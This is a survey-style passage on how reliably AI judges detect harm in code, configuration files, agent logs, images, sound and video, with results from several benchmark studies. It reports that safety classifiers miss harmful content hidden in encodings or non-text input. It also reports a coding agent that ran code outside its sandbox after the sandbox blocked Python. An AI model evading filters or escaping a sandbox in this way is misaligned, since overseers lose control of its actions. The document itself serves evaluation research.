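*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) also changed only the prompt. A GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two sets of software tests fell from 77% to 63% when the prompt contained a distraction. Testers who compare two coding systems therefore need to keep the whole prompt the same, including any information about who wrote the code.

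Current models can make few errors on short, self-contained programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models Python and Java programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted about 1% of the faulty programs and, after Farrag had corrected errors in the labels, rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well raised the rejection rate for correct programs to 5.9%. In a separate study that Farrag cites, twelve other models reviewed code that describes computer hardware and rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, so low error rates in one programming language may not carry over to another.

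If people label code by reading it, their labels are also less independent of a model judge's than they seem. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names can confuse both people and models, so a judge could agree with human raters because both made the same mistake.

### Tables, settings, queries and tool calls

Other structured text also depends on details that are easy to overlook. In a table of medicine doses, the unit may appear only in the column heading, and confusing milligrams with micrograms changes the dose by a factor of 1,000. The effect of a numeric setting in a program's configuration file may depend on code stored elsewhere. Leaving one condition out of a database query can make it delete every customer's record instead of just one.

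To find out whether the format itself affects a judge, a tester would keep the harmful content fixed and change only how it is written. For example, all of these could delete the accounts of people who had not logged in for more than a day:

| Format | Content |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Delete every account that has been inactive for more than one day. |
| Configuration file | `delete_accounts_after_inactive_days: 1` |
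| Database query | `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < CURRENT_DATE - 1;` |
| Tool call | `{"tool": "delete_accounts", "inactive_more_than_days": 1}` |

As with the charcoal grill, the tester would also need harmless versions, perhaps with a limit of ten years. The four versions above are not perfectly matched, because the query runs once, while the setting may keep deleting accounts for as long as the program runs.

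Researchers do not seem to have published a test of this kind for safety judges reading tables, configuration files, database queries or tool calls, though one may exist. The studies of code are a poor substitute. For instance, many tool calls contain no comments, so a judge's response to misleading comments in code is little evidence of how it would judge tool calls.

The closest work on safety judges concerns text in unusual encodings. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) examines whether a safety classifier that passes harmful content after a change of encoding failed to decode the content, or decoded it and still returned "safe". The researchers trained a simple model, called a probe, to detect the content in ordinary text from the classifier's internal activity, then applied the probe unchanged to the encoded versions. If the probe finds the content but the classifier passes it, the problem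 lies in how the classifier reaches its verdict.

This diagnosis was possible less often than it first appeared. The probe seemed to give usable results for 17 of 19 encodings on one classifier and 12 of 19 on another under a standard significance test, but for only 6 and 7 after the researchers controlled for text length. The encodings included ciphers, which are much further from ordinary writing than tables or database queries.

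A judge can also fail because it cannot accept the format. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a text-only classifier missed almost all of 100 plainly written harmful requests when they were moved out of the text input. A classifier that accepted several kinds of input blocked 99 of them whether or not they were moved.

Berman and colleagues provide some evidence about how well models judge consistency in scientific notation, though not about how well they judge harm. They gave eight open models four descriptions of the same physical system: code, equations, ordinary language and a series of numbers. The models had to decide whether all four agreed and, if not, which was wrong. The models reported a disagreement in 63% of cases where the code was faulty, but also in 47% of cases where nothing was wrong.

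Replacing the names in the code with meaningless ones made the models 6 points less likely to identify a faulty equation, even though the equation had not changed. A judge's ability to detect faults in one format can therefore depend on the content shown with it. The study does not show which format is hardest to judge, because the faults in the code, equations and text were not equivalent.

### Running the code and analysing it

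A tester can find out what the clean-up script does to a particular folder by creating dummy files of known ages, running the script in an isolated environment and checking which files remain. This avoids the problem described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), that judges overvalue tidy names and helpful comments and undervalue faults that appear only when code runs.

The judge must not be able to bypass the isolation. Farrag also tested a coding agent that had permission to run Python. When its isolated environment blocked the Python interpreter, the agent's automatic approval system let it run code outside that environment. This caused no reported damage in a study of short exercises, but it could be serious with malicious code.

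Running programs helped most when the judge was weaker at reading them. In Berman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning gained 9 points of accuracy when it could run and modify the simulations it was judging. Gemini 3.7 Flash with extensive reasoning was already right 93% of the time, and gained 2 points. Judges sometimes rejected a faulty program without finding the fault. Even with extensive reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified none of the real causes in 31% of the faulty programs it correctly rejected, according to a model that graded its explanations.

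The benefit of running the code also depends on the tests used. Farrag showed the judges the results of running each program on the examples in its written requirement. Wrong rejections fell by only 1.5 points, and with the corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the remaining faults appeared only with unusual inputs that the examples did not cover, such as very large or negative numbers.

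Tests can themselves be faulty. Farrag found that an earlier study's release of a widely used set of programming problems defined its tests but never ran them. All 533 programs labelled correct passed, as did 252 labelled faulty. When Farrag ran the tests properly, 26 of the programs labelled correct failed and none of those labelled faulty passed.

Stronger tests still missed faults. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first check of the labels, including many that the judges had rejected. Correcting these labels lowered the judges' measured rate of rejecting correct programs from 10.6% to 3.7%. However, Farrag mainly checked programs that at least one judge had rejected. Faulty programs that every judge accepted were less likely to be found, so the judges' true miss rate could be higher than the reported 1%.

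A run can also miss dormant behaviour. If the clean-up script deleted recent files only on the first day of the month, a test on any other day would find nothing wrong. Missing dependencies can also hide harmful behaviour. The script above needs a function called `age_in_days`, and without it the script stops before deleting anything. A tester might record the script as harmless, but it would delete recent files on a computer that had the function.

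Program analysis can find some of this behaviour without running the code. It can trace which files reach the delete command and under what conditions, including a condition that holds only once a month. *LLMxCPG* (2025) combines this approach with a language model, using a map of the program's structure to choose which parts the model reads. But analysis may not reveal what a program will do if it downloads instructions or takes its settings from a missing file. No general method can determine what every program will do.

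Giving a judge the results of an analysis can create new errors if the judge accepts them without checking. Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ samples when the reported result was "vulnerable", but also 32 points more of the harmless ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which removing unverifiable comments protected judges better than telling them to distrust the comments. Testers can also record a judge's verdict before showing it the tool's result, and keep the verdict and the result separate.

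Some harm depends on who uses the code. A script that erases a disk is useful to someone recycling their own laptop but destructive on a hospital's server. The script does the same thing in both places, so running or analysing it is not enough to determine whether its use is harmful. The judge also needs information about whose disk it is and whether the owner agreed.

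## Agent logs and the harm they do not record

An agent's log can look harmless even when the agent's actions were not. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) illustrate this with an invented case in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. A user asks an agent to email a slide deck to an internal group, and the agent does so. The group's membership list includes an address outside the company, so the deck goes to an outsider. The log gives only the group's name, so the email looks routine to a judge that reads only the log. The judge would have to look up the membership list to find the harm.

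Observability is the degree to which the material a judge receives contains evidence of the harm. Suppose one agent sends a confidential email to a group that includes outsiders, and another sends the same email to a group that contains only employees. If the logs don't list the group's members, the two logs are identical, and a judge that reads only logs cannot tell the cases apart. Over many such pairs, its recall and specificity add up to 100%, however capable it is. If 30% of harmful cases have logs identical to harmless ones, a judge that marks those logs as safe cannot have a recall above 70%.

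Evidence about an agent's actions can come from its log, also called its trajectory, or from the environment state, meaning the files, accounts and other objects that exist during or after the task. For a robot in a simulator, the environment state is the positions of objects. Safety testers usually give a judge the trajectory. If they check the environment at all, they mostly use code written in advance.

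### What the log and the environment each reveal

Setia and colleagues compared three judges that used the same model and definition of harm but had access to different evidence:

- The trajectory judge received the task, the agent's log and its final message.
- The state judge could inspect the environment with read-only tools but did not receive the log.
- The combined judge received the log and could also inspect the environment.

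The researchers used three sets of cases. Two came from DecodingTrust, a platform for testing agents, and involved work with files or in a web browser. The researchers confirmed each harm in these two sets by inspecting the environment separately from the judges. The third set was OS-Harm, a 2025 collection of tests in which an agent operates a desktop computer. It covers harmful requests from users, instructions planted in material the agent reads, and the agent's own mistakes.

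The table shows how many harmful cases each judge found. "Either judge" means that the trajectory judge, the state judge or both flagged the case.

| Set | Harmful cases | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either judge | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |
| Total | 127 | 76 | 99 | 109 | 102 |

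Of the 127 harms, the trajectory judge and the state judge both caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the trajectory judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. Flagging a case when either judge reported harm caught 86% of harms, compared with 60% for the trajectory judge and 78% for the state judge. These figures depend on the mix of cases, because the trajectory judge did much worse in the browser than elsewhere. The effect of a typed command is usually clear from its text, but a record of a mouse click may reveal little about what the click did.

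Many of the harms that only the state judge found had ordinary-looking logs. In one case, the agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a different one. The log recorded that the agent had written a card to the browser, but not that this replaced the user's card.

Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge found came from OS-Harm. In these eight cases, the harm was that the agent followed an instruction it should have refused, though it left the computer unchanged. A judge that sees only the final state cannot detect a failed attempt to do harm that left no trace.

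Detecting some harms requires both kinds of evidence. In one case, an agent deleted a user's documents. The state judge missed the deletion because it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, and the trajectory judge passed the log even though it contained the delete command. The combined judge detected the harm. A state judge can also miss harm if it checks before a harmful program has taken effect.

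### Why one judge with all the evidence found less harm than two

The combined judge found 102 harms, seven fewer than the trajectory and state judges found between them. Setia and colleagues attribute this to a drop in effort. On the 150 OS-Harm cases, the state judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls and the combined judge made 12.6, although both had the same budget. The averages for calls that gathered evidence were 18.5 and 7.4. Once the combined judge had an account of what had happened, it did less to check it. In one browser case, it missed a harm that the state judge found.

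Fewer tool calls do not necessarily mean a worse investigation, because the log may already contain some of the information the judge would otherwise use tools to find. The combined judge also found three more harms in total than the state judge did. It missed more than the state judge only in the browser, where the difference was one case, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it missed more does not hold overall.

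Two judges also have two chances to flag each case, so together they always find at least as much harm as either one alone. A fairer test of Setia and colleagues' explanation would run the combined judge twice and flag a case if either run did. The extra chance added few false alarms on OS-Harm, where the two judges together raised 15 and the combined judge raised 14. However, five of the seven additional harms also came from OS-Harm, and the advantage on each of the other sets was one case.

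Giving one judge both kinds of evidence is still better than giving it only the log. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 records of agents searching the web, managing data and using office software. Judges could inspect a recreation of the final environment for the data and office tasks, and could use web tools for the search tasks. The average F1 score rose from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek V3.2. More rounds of interaction also improved the scores, but more reasoning effort did not do so consistently. The judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, so the size of the gain may differ when they assess harm.

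### False alarms and the OS-Harm labels

The state judge raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of the 86 harmless OS-Harm cases, compared with six for the trajectory judge. If only 5% of cases were harmful and the OS-Harm error rates still applied, the trajectory judge would be expected to flag about 10% of cases, and at least one of the two judges would be expected to flag about 20%. Using both judges is therefore a good way to find harmful cases but a poor way to estimate how common they are, unless the tester corrects for the errors.

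Some of the 14 false alarms may be real harm. People labelled the OS-Harm cases from the trajectories, so they could have missed damage that appeared only in the environment. If the state judge found such damage, its finding would count as a false alarm. OS-Harm therefore probably underestimates the benefit of inspecting the environment.

Setia and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the state judge mistook signs of disturbance for damage. They suggest requiring the judge to connect each finding to a specific file or other object, and to give no verdict if it cannot. People could test both explanations by inspecting the environment in the 14 disputed cases.

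For OS-Harm, the state judge read recordings of the screens and the original files, without access to a live computer. The trajectory judge received the log and a caption of the final screen, so the two judges' evidence overlapped more than it did in the DecodingTrust sets.

A judge can also raise few false alarms because it often gives no verdict. The state judge raised none in the browser, but it gave no verdict in 26 of the 53 harmless cases there. The samples were generally small, each set used only one agent model, and there were no repeat runs to check whether the judges' verdicts were stable.

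Disagreements between the judges can help testers decide which cases people should review. On OS-Harm, the trajectory and state judges disagreed on 24 of 147 cases, 14 of which were harmful. When the judges agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time. Counting a case as harmful whenever either judge flagged it would have been wrong in 20% of all cases. But reviewing only the disagreements would miss another 14 harmful cases that both judges passed.

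### State checks written in advance

A state check is a coded test of whether a specified condition holds in the environment. It takes little compute and returns the same result every time, but its author has to anticipate how the harm might occur. For example, a check for a stolen file in one folder will miss a copy in another.

Each DecodingTrust task came with a state check. Setia and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that the agent would cause the same harm in a different way, for example by using a different destination folder or file name. In the 32 file cases where they expected the original checks to fail, the checks detected none of the harms and the state judge detected 28. Across all 44 harmful file cases, the checks detected eight and the state judge 39.

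The total is low mainly because of which cases were chosen. With the tasks in their original form, the checks gave the correct result in seven of eight file cases and all 15 harmful browser cases. The study shows that narrow checks fail when agents take routes the checks' designers did not foresee, but it does not estimate how often agents do this in practice. Setia and colleagues note that a broader check could compare the whole environment before and after the task. This would catch a file copied to an unexpected folder, as long as the comparison included that folder.

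Checks can be wrong even when they cover the right objects. Shi and colleagues found that the scripts supplied with one set of office tasks could mislabel unusual cases, so they inspected every trajectory from that set by hand.

A state judge is more flexible but costs more, averaging $0.51 per OS-Harm case with GPT-4.1. Setia and colleagues recommend running it once on a set of tests to find harms that the existing checks miss, then writing new checks for those harms. Testers can then rerun the new checks at little cost.

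### Long logs

Even when the log contains all the evidence, a judge may not use it correctly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for actions that went beyond their task. It detected unrequested file changes largely by comparing the files before and after each run, but gave the log to a judge for four other questions, including whether the agent had followed its instructions.

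Three annotators labelled 200 logs, and the researchers compared the majority labels with the judges' verdicts. The researchers told the annotators to consider only what the log showed, so the comparison tests how well judges read logs and cannot reveal harm that the logs omit.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash: agreement | Kappa | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 0.85 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
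| Did it follow its instructions? | 72.0% | 0.37 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| Did it make unnecessary changes to its environment? | 92.5% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Did it use excessive resources? | 93.5% | −0.02 | 98.0% | −0.01 |

Gemini was good at judging whether the agent had read the right files, which requires comparing a list of files with the actions in the log. It was worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action and working out their combined result. Do and colleagues found that disagreements with people were concentrated in exceptionally long logs.

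The high agreement on changes to the environment is misleading. If the agreement and kappa figures cover the same 200 logs, people must have found only one violation. Both models missed it, and Gemini flagged 14 other logs and Claude flagged three. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people 99.5% of the time, more often than either model.

Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, but the check still provides no evidence that the judges can detect this kind of violation. Gemini, which also produced the study's published violation rates, wrongly flagged about 7% of logs in the labelled sample. False alarms alone could therefore explain many of the lower published rates. They would not explain the highest rate, 53%, unless they were much more common for that agent and type of task.

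The length of a log also affects how much detail a judge can receive. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench, which contains 931 human-labelled records of agents using phone apps. The judges decided whether the agent had completed its task, and their accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across six judging methods and five models. People also found some cases difficult, and pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences.

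Showing the judge 48 screenshots spread across the task, instead of only the last one, raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. But when Wang and colleagues kept the total amount of image data fixed, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones. When image data is limited, a tester therefore has to balance the risk of missing an event against the risk of making the screenshots too small to read.

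Wang and colleagues also examined cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, there were 48 such cases. The most common cause, in 12 of them, was that the judge relied too heavily on the final screen and missed evidence from earlier in the task. In another seven, the agent had changed something that no screenshot showed.

These mistakes made the judges overlook successful work, and they could also make a safety judge overlook harm. For example, an agent might post a customer's phone number publicly and then return to the home screen. A judge that focused on the home screen would miss the post. If the app gave no sign that the post was public, even the full set of screenshots might not show the harm.

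### Harm spread over several steps

A judge can detect some harm only by considering several steps together. An agent might copy a client list into a shared folder and, 40 steps later, make that folder public. Each action could be reasonable on its own. A judge given short excerpts may never see both actions, and one given the whole log still has to connect them.

The MobileJudgeBench results suggest that judges can lose track of such connections. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, 78 cases were misjudged by at least four of the five methods, and in 71 of these the judges accepted a failed task as successful. In 27 cases, the agent had completed only part of the task. In another 27, it had not met a condition in the request, such as finding the nearest car park. Judges would also need to track conditions and earlier actions to recognise harm spread over several steps, although MobileJudgeBench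 does not test this directly.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harmless-sounding requests that lead to harm during the task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73% of tasks when it worked alone and 93% in a system that divided tasks among several agents. In a smaller experiment, dividing the tasks raised the rate from 28% to 79%. Giving Claude the complete list of subtasks and asking it to work out the original request did not restore its caution. A judge has a different job from an agent, but this result suggests that a judge may see every step and still not recognise what the steps add up to.

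### Judges with a rule for each task

A judge has less to work out if the tester specifies what would count as harm in each task. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, a user asks an agent to copy feedback from a file into a student's essay, and the file contains abusive text. The rule for that task counts the agent's behaviour as harmful if the agent inserts the abusive text. The judge therefore mainly checks the log for that action rather than for any possible harm.

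Ding and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with independent expert labels on 250 tasks. The agents being judged were Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone and CoAct-1, a system in which GPT-5 plans the work and Claude operates the computer.

| Type of harm | Tasks | Claude alone: agreement | Kappa | CoAct-1: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential phishing | 64 | 98.4% | 0.97 | 96.9% | 0.82 |
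| Malware | 32 | 96.9% | 0.93 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Data theft | 25 | 100% | 1.00 | 96.0% | 0.78 |
| Illegal content | 25 | 92.0% | 0.78 | 96.0% | 0.87 |
| Risky financial websites | 20 | 95.0% | 0.89 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fraud and forgery | 19 | 94.7% | 0.89 | 84.2% | 0.67 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 100% | 1.00 | 92.3% | 0.81 |
| Harassment | 12 | 100% | 1.00 | 91.7% | 0.63 |
| System sabotage, code injection and deceptive agreements | 40 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
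| All tasks | 250 | 97.6% | 0.95 | 96.4% | 0.86 |

This is much closer agreement than Do and colleagues found on whether coding agents had followed their instructions. The specific rules probably helped, although the judges, agents and tasks also differed.

Agreement was lowest for fraud and forgery by CoAct-1, where the judge raised two false alarms and missed one harmful case out of 19. Differences between categories are uncertain because many contain few tasks. For harassment by CoAct-1, a single miss reduced kappa to 0.63. CoAct-1 behaved harmfully in most tasks, which leaves few harmless cases for measuring false alarms. Only six of its 64 phishing cases were harmless, and the judge flagged one of them.

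*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also gave a judge a rule for each task, for agents that ordered food, used shops or booked travel. Two people checked each of the judge's verdicts and corrected fewer than 5%. They may have accepted some mistakes because they were reviewing verdicts rather than labelling the cases independently. A different judge model agreed with the original one at a kappa of 0.93, but both models read the same logs, so both would have lacked any evidence the logs left out.

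Rules for individual tasks share a weakness with state checks, because the tester has to anticipate the harm. A judge can recognise different ways of carrying out the action a rule describes, which a coded check may not, but it could still pass an unrelated harm. The wording of rules can also matter, as Weng and colleagues found when they reworded policies for judging agents' actions.

### The agent's own account

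An agent writes part of its own log: it chooses which tools to call, explains its actions and usually ends by reporting what it has done. A judge that accepts a statement such as "I deleted only the duplicate files" without checking may repeat the agent's mistake. Information from tools can also be false. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had information about a user's allergy but ordered an unsafe product because someone had tampered with the product information. A judge that relied on the same product information could wrongly rate the order as safe.

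Setia and colleagues tested whether the way a task was presented affected verdicts when the harmful action and its result stayed the same. The trajectory judge detected the harm in one of six runs when the task included a claim that the work was authorised, and in four of six when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), so the test does not establish that the claim affected the verdicts. The state judge, which did not receive the log, detected the harm in all 30 runs of the experiment.

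The trajectory judge's explanations are consistent with this. In 16 of its 31 misses on the DecodingTrust sets, the judge mentioned that the agent had acted as instructed. It did so in one of its 35 correct detections. But the researchers chose which phrases to count after reading the misses, so the pattern needs testing on new cases. They also counted the phrases automatically, without checking whether the judge had relied on that reason for its verdict.

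There is less evidence that the agent's own statements mislead judges. In Setia and colleagues' experiment, asking the agent for a compliance report instead of a one-line confirmation had no clear effect. The trajectory judge found the harm in four of six runs with the report and three of six with the confirmation. The agent's statements were selective but true, and it refused to confirm an action that had not happened. In MobileJudgeBench, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and did not change Qwen's. The agents in these studies had little reason to deceive, so the results do not show how judges would handle an agent that lied about its actions.

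## Images, sound and video

Researchers use "multimodal judging" for two tasks. In one, a user sends a model a picture or recording, the model answers in text, and the judge grades the answer. In the other, a model generates a picture, sound or video, and the judge grades that material.

Suppose a user photographs a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. If the model replies that the mushroom is a death cap and could kill the user, the judge can pass the answer from the text alone, but to assess the reply "Yes, fry it in butter" it needs to know what the photograph shows. A generated video seldom comes with a sentence that names the danger, so the judge has to recognise the danger in the picture and sound. Good results on text answers therefore do not validate a judge for generated images, sound or video.

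### Judging text answers with and without the image

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges need to see the image. They took their requests from a 2025 collection in which the danger lies in the combination of picture and words. In one request, the user writes "I am going to print a million of these" under a picture of banknotes.

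The researchers translated the requests into Japanese and collected answers from five models. Two native speakers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a third person settled disagreements. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as unsafe. Two judge models, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4o, then scored the 400 cases with and without the image, and with and without a reference answer (a good response written by a person).

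The table gives precision and recall for unsafe answers. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe answers and for safe answers.

| Judge | Image | Reference answer | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
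| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Without a reference answer, seeing the image raised precision and recall, but both judges still missed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers. With a reference answer, the image made less difference. It raised Gemini's precision but not its recall, and GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.66 with or without the image.

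The reference answer probably gives a judge that cannot see the image some of the information in it. For the banknote request, the judge can work out what the user wants to print because the reference answer describes printing money as a serious crime. But someone has to write a reference answer for every request.

Reference answers also caused false alarms. GPT-4o marked down safe but very short answers, such as "No", because they differed from the detailed reference. People rated roughly 10% of the answers unsafe. At that rate, GPT-4o's precision and recall imply a reported harm rate of about 8% with the image alone and about 25% with the image and the reference. Gemini with both would report about 9%, close to the human figure only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel.

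At a 10% rate, each recall figure also rests on only about 40 unsafe answers. Gemini's recall rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when it was given the image, a difference of one or two answers. Agreement with people was modest in every condition. Kappa was 0.20 to 0.30 without a reference and 0.45 to 0.55 with one, compared with 0.68 between the two native speakers.

The judges' errors also differed between the models they graded. Given the image and the reference, GPT-4o scored GPT-5's answers 0.85 points higher than people did, its largest overestimate, and scored two other models lower than people did. Noe and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a bias toward its own model family. However, GPT-4o also overrated another company's model by 0.71 points, so the cause may instead be a bias toward detailed answers.

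The human raters also recorded whether each model had recognised the picture. Of the 38 answers where it clearly had not, 25 were safe but useless, four were safe and useful, and nine were unsafe, for example because the model recommended a different dangerous action from the one the user had asked about. A judge without the image may miss this kind of mistake, because the answer can be coherent and still describe the wrong object.

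### False alarms on harmless requests

Judges that see only text can be much less accurate when the request is harmless. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) collected answers from 20 models to harmful and harmless requests, many of which included an image. Three trained judges read the text of each request and answer, but did not see the image, and decided by majority vote. People labelled 2,869 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.75 before a third annotator settled disagreements.

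On harmful requests, the judges' majority vote had a false-alarm rate of 0.100 and a miss rate of 0.183. On harmless requests, those rates rose to 0.234 and 0.422. The judges flagged 352 of the 1,435 answers to harmless requests, while people found 45 harmful. The miss rate implies that the judges caught about 26 of those 45, for a precision of about 7%. Precision was low partly because few answers were harmful and partly because the false-alarm rate was higher than on harmful requests.

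The next table shows each judge's error rates on the harmless requests. The last column applies those rates to the 1,435 answers.

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harm rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 43.7% | 33.3% | 44% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% | 33.3% | 32% |
| BeaverDam-7B | 8.9% | 51.1% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 23.4% | 42.2% | 25% |

People found a harm rate of 3%. Tan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to sensitive vocabulary. For example, all three judges flagged a harmless answer that discussed opening an account on an adult platform and gave advice on privacy settings.

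The judges' instructions may be another cause, because how fully a model complied is a reasonable measure of harm only when compliance would be harmful. StrongREJECT's prompt tells the judge to imagine a malicious user and grade how well the answer helps with the request, so a good answer to a harmless request should score highly. The HarmBench classifier decides whether the answer is an example of the requested behaviour, though its rules also require the answer itself to be harmful. BeaverDam-7B, which receives only the question and the answer, raised far fewer false alarms.

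BeaverDam-7B also missed about half of the harmful answers. In one case, a model answered a harmless request by encouraging people to join the Tide Pod Challenge, which involves biting into capsules of laundry detergent. Only StrongREJECT flagged the answer, so the majority vote passed it. None of the judges saw the images, so these results do not show how much image access would have helped.

### Why matching averages are not enough

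Some researchers validate a judge by comparing its average score with the average human score. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations in which a user asks three questions about a photograph. In one, the photograph shows people near the edge of a cliff. The user asks what one of them is doing, then how close that person is to the overhang, and finally which part of the rock might give way. Each question could be innocent, but together they suggest a plan to hurt someone.

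The judge, GPT-5 mini, scored each set of answers from 1 to 5, for safety awareness when the user's aim was harmful and for helpfulness when it was harmless. People scored a random sample of 50 cases with the same rubric. For conversations that became harmful gradually, the judge's average for safety awareness was 2.77 and the human average was 2.81. For those that began with a harmful aim, the averages were 3.01 and 3.00. The averages for helpfulness differed by 0.03 in both types of conversation.

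These figures do not establish that the judge and the people agreed on individual cases. An invented example shows how far apart they could be:

| Answer | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

The averages match exactly, even though the judge ranked the answers in reverse. GPT-5 mini is unlikely to be this bad, but matching averages do not rule out large errors in both directions. Those errors might not cancel on another model's answers, so the judge could distort a comparison between models. A table of paired scores or a measure of agreement such as kappa would reveal these errors.

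The sample is also small. If the 50 cases were split evenly across the two types of conversation and the two scores, each average would come from 12 or 13 cases. With individual scores varying by about a point, chance could easily move such an average by 0.3, so a gap of 0.04 is partly luck.

Liu and colleagues also had the judge score the same answers three times. The standard deviation of its average scores was at most 0.07 for the five models they tested. This is evidence that the averages are reliable, not that they are valid. Individual scores can change even when the average over many cases stays the same.

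The rubric also gives a low safety-awareness score, 1 or 2, both to answers that help with the harmful aim and to blanket refusals with no useful safety information. A model could therefore get a low average by refusing too much, so a tester cannot convert that average into a harm rate.

### Text answers to sound and video

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) obtained better agreement on requests that combined pictures, video and speech. They converted each of 972 harmful text requests into 24 forms, such as an image with a spoken instruction. Eleven models answered in text. Five general models then voted on whether the tested model had understood the input, whether it had refused and whether its answer was harmful.

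Three people labelled 500 of the answers, and the researchers compared the majority human label with the judges' majority vote.

| Question | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model understand the input? | 94.2% | 0.86 |
| Did it refuse? | 92.8% | 0.83 |
| Was the answer harmful? | 89.6% | 0.78 |
| Average | 92.2% | 0.82 |

The average overstates how well the judges recognised harm, which had the lowest agreement of the three. The judges disagreed with people about harm in 52 of the 500 answers, an accuracy of 89.6%. The published precision and F1 score imply a recall of about 89% and a specificity of about 90%, in a sample where roughly 43% of the answers were harmful.

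Those error rates cannot apply equally to every model. Pan and colleagues report a harm rate of 3.9% for Gemini 3 Flash on requests in a single form, such as text alone or an image alone, well below the 10% of harmless answers the judges wrongly flagged in the sample. Plain refusals probably cause fewer false alarms than the other harmless answers in the sample. People also reviewed the 11.6% of harm verdicts on which the judges split three to two, so the benchmark's final figures are not fully automatic.

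Every request began as text, so the judges could assess each answer using the original wording and did not need to interpret pictures or recordings. To check whether the tested model understood its input, the researchers asked it to describe that input, and the judges compared the description with the original wording. The 92.2% accuracy therefore applies to grading text answers to requests converted from text. A video from a user's phone has no original wording to compare with, so a tester should expect more errors on ordinary recordings.

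Checking understanding does solve another problem. A model that cannot make out a spoken request may give a harmless answer by accident and look safe. Pan and colleagues therefore use a conditional rate:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs ÷ all understood inputs

Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 harmful recordings and gives harmful answers to 24 of those, and all its other answers are harmless. Its ordinary attack success rate is 24% (24 of 100), and its conditional rate is 40% (24 of 60). The conditional rate is a better guide to how the model might behave once it can understand recordings more reliably. However, it leaves out harm caused by misunderstanding, such as the nine unsafe answers in the Japanese study from models that had not recognised the picture. Testers can report both rates to cover both problems.

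### Judging generated video and sound

When a model generates the video, the judge has to assess the picture and sound directly. For *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 32,592 clips, most of them five or six seconds long, from four systems that generate video with sound. The three model judges, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, all gave the same verdict on 62.29% of the clips. Three human experts, working independently, all agreed on 96.26%, with a kappa of 0.93.

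The researchers inspected the judges' verdicts and found that the judges had missed some harm that depended on picture and sound together. They therefore used the experts' majority vote for their published results.

The rate of unanimity limits how accurate the judges can be on average, because at least one judge must be wrong whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 37.71% of the clips, so their average error rate was at least 12.6% and their average accuracy was at most 87.4%. Their accuracy could be lower, because unanimous judges can all be wrong.

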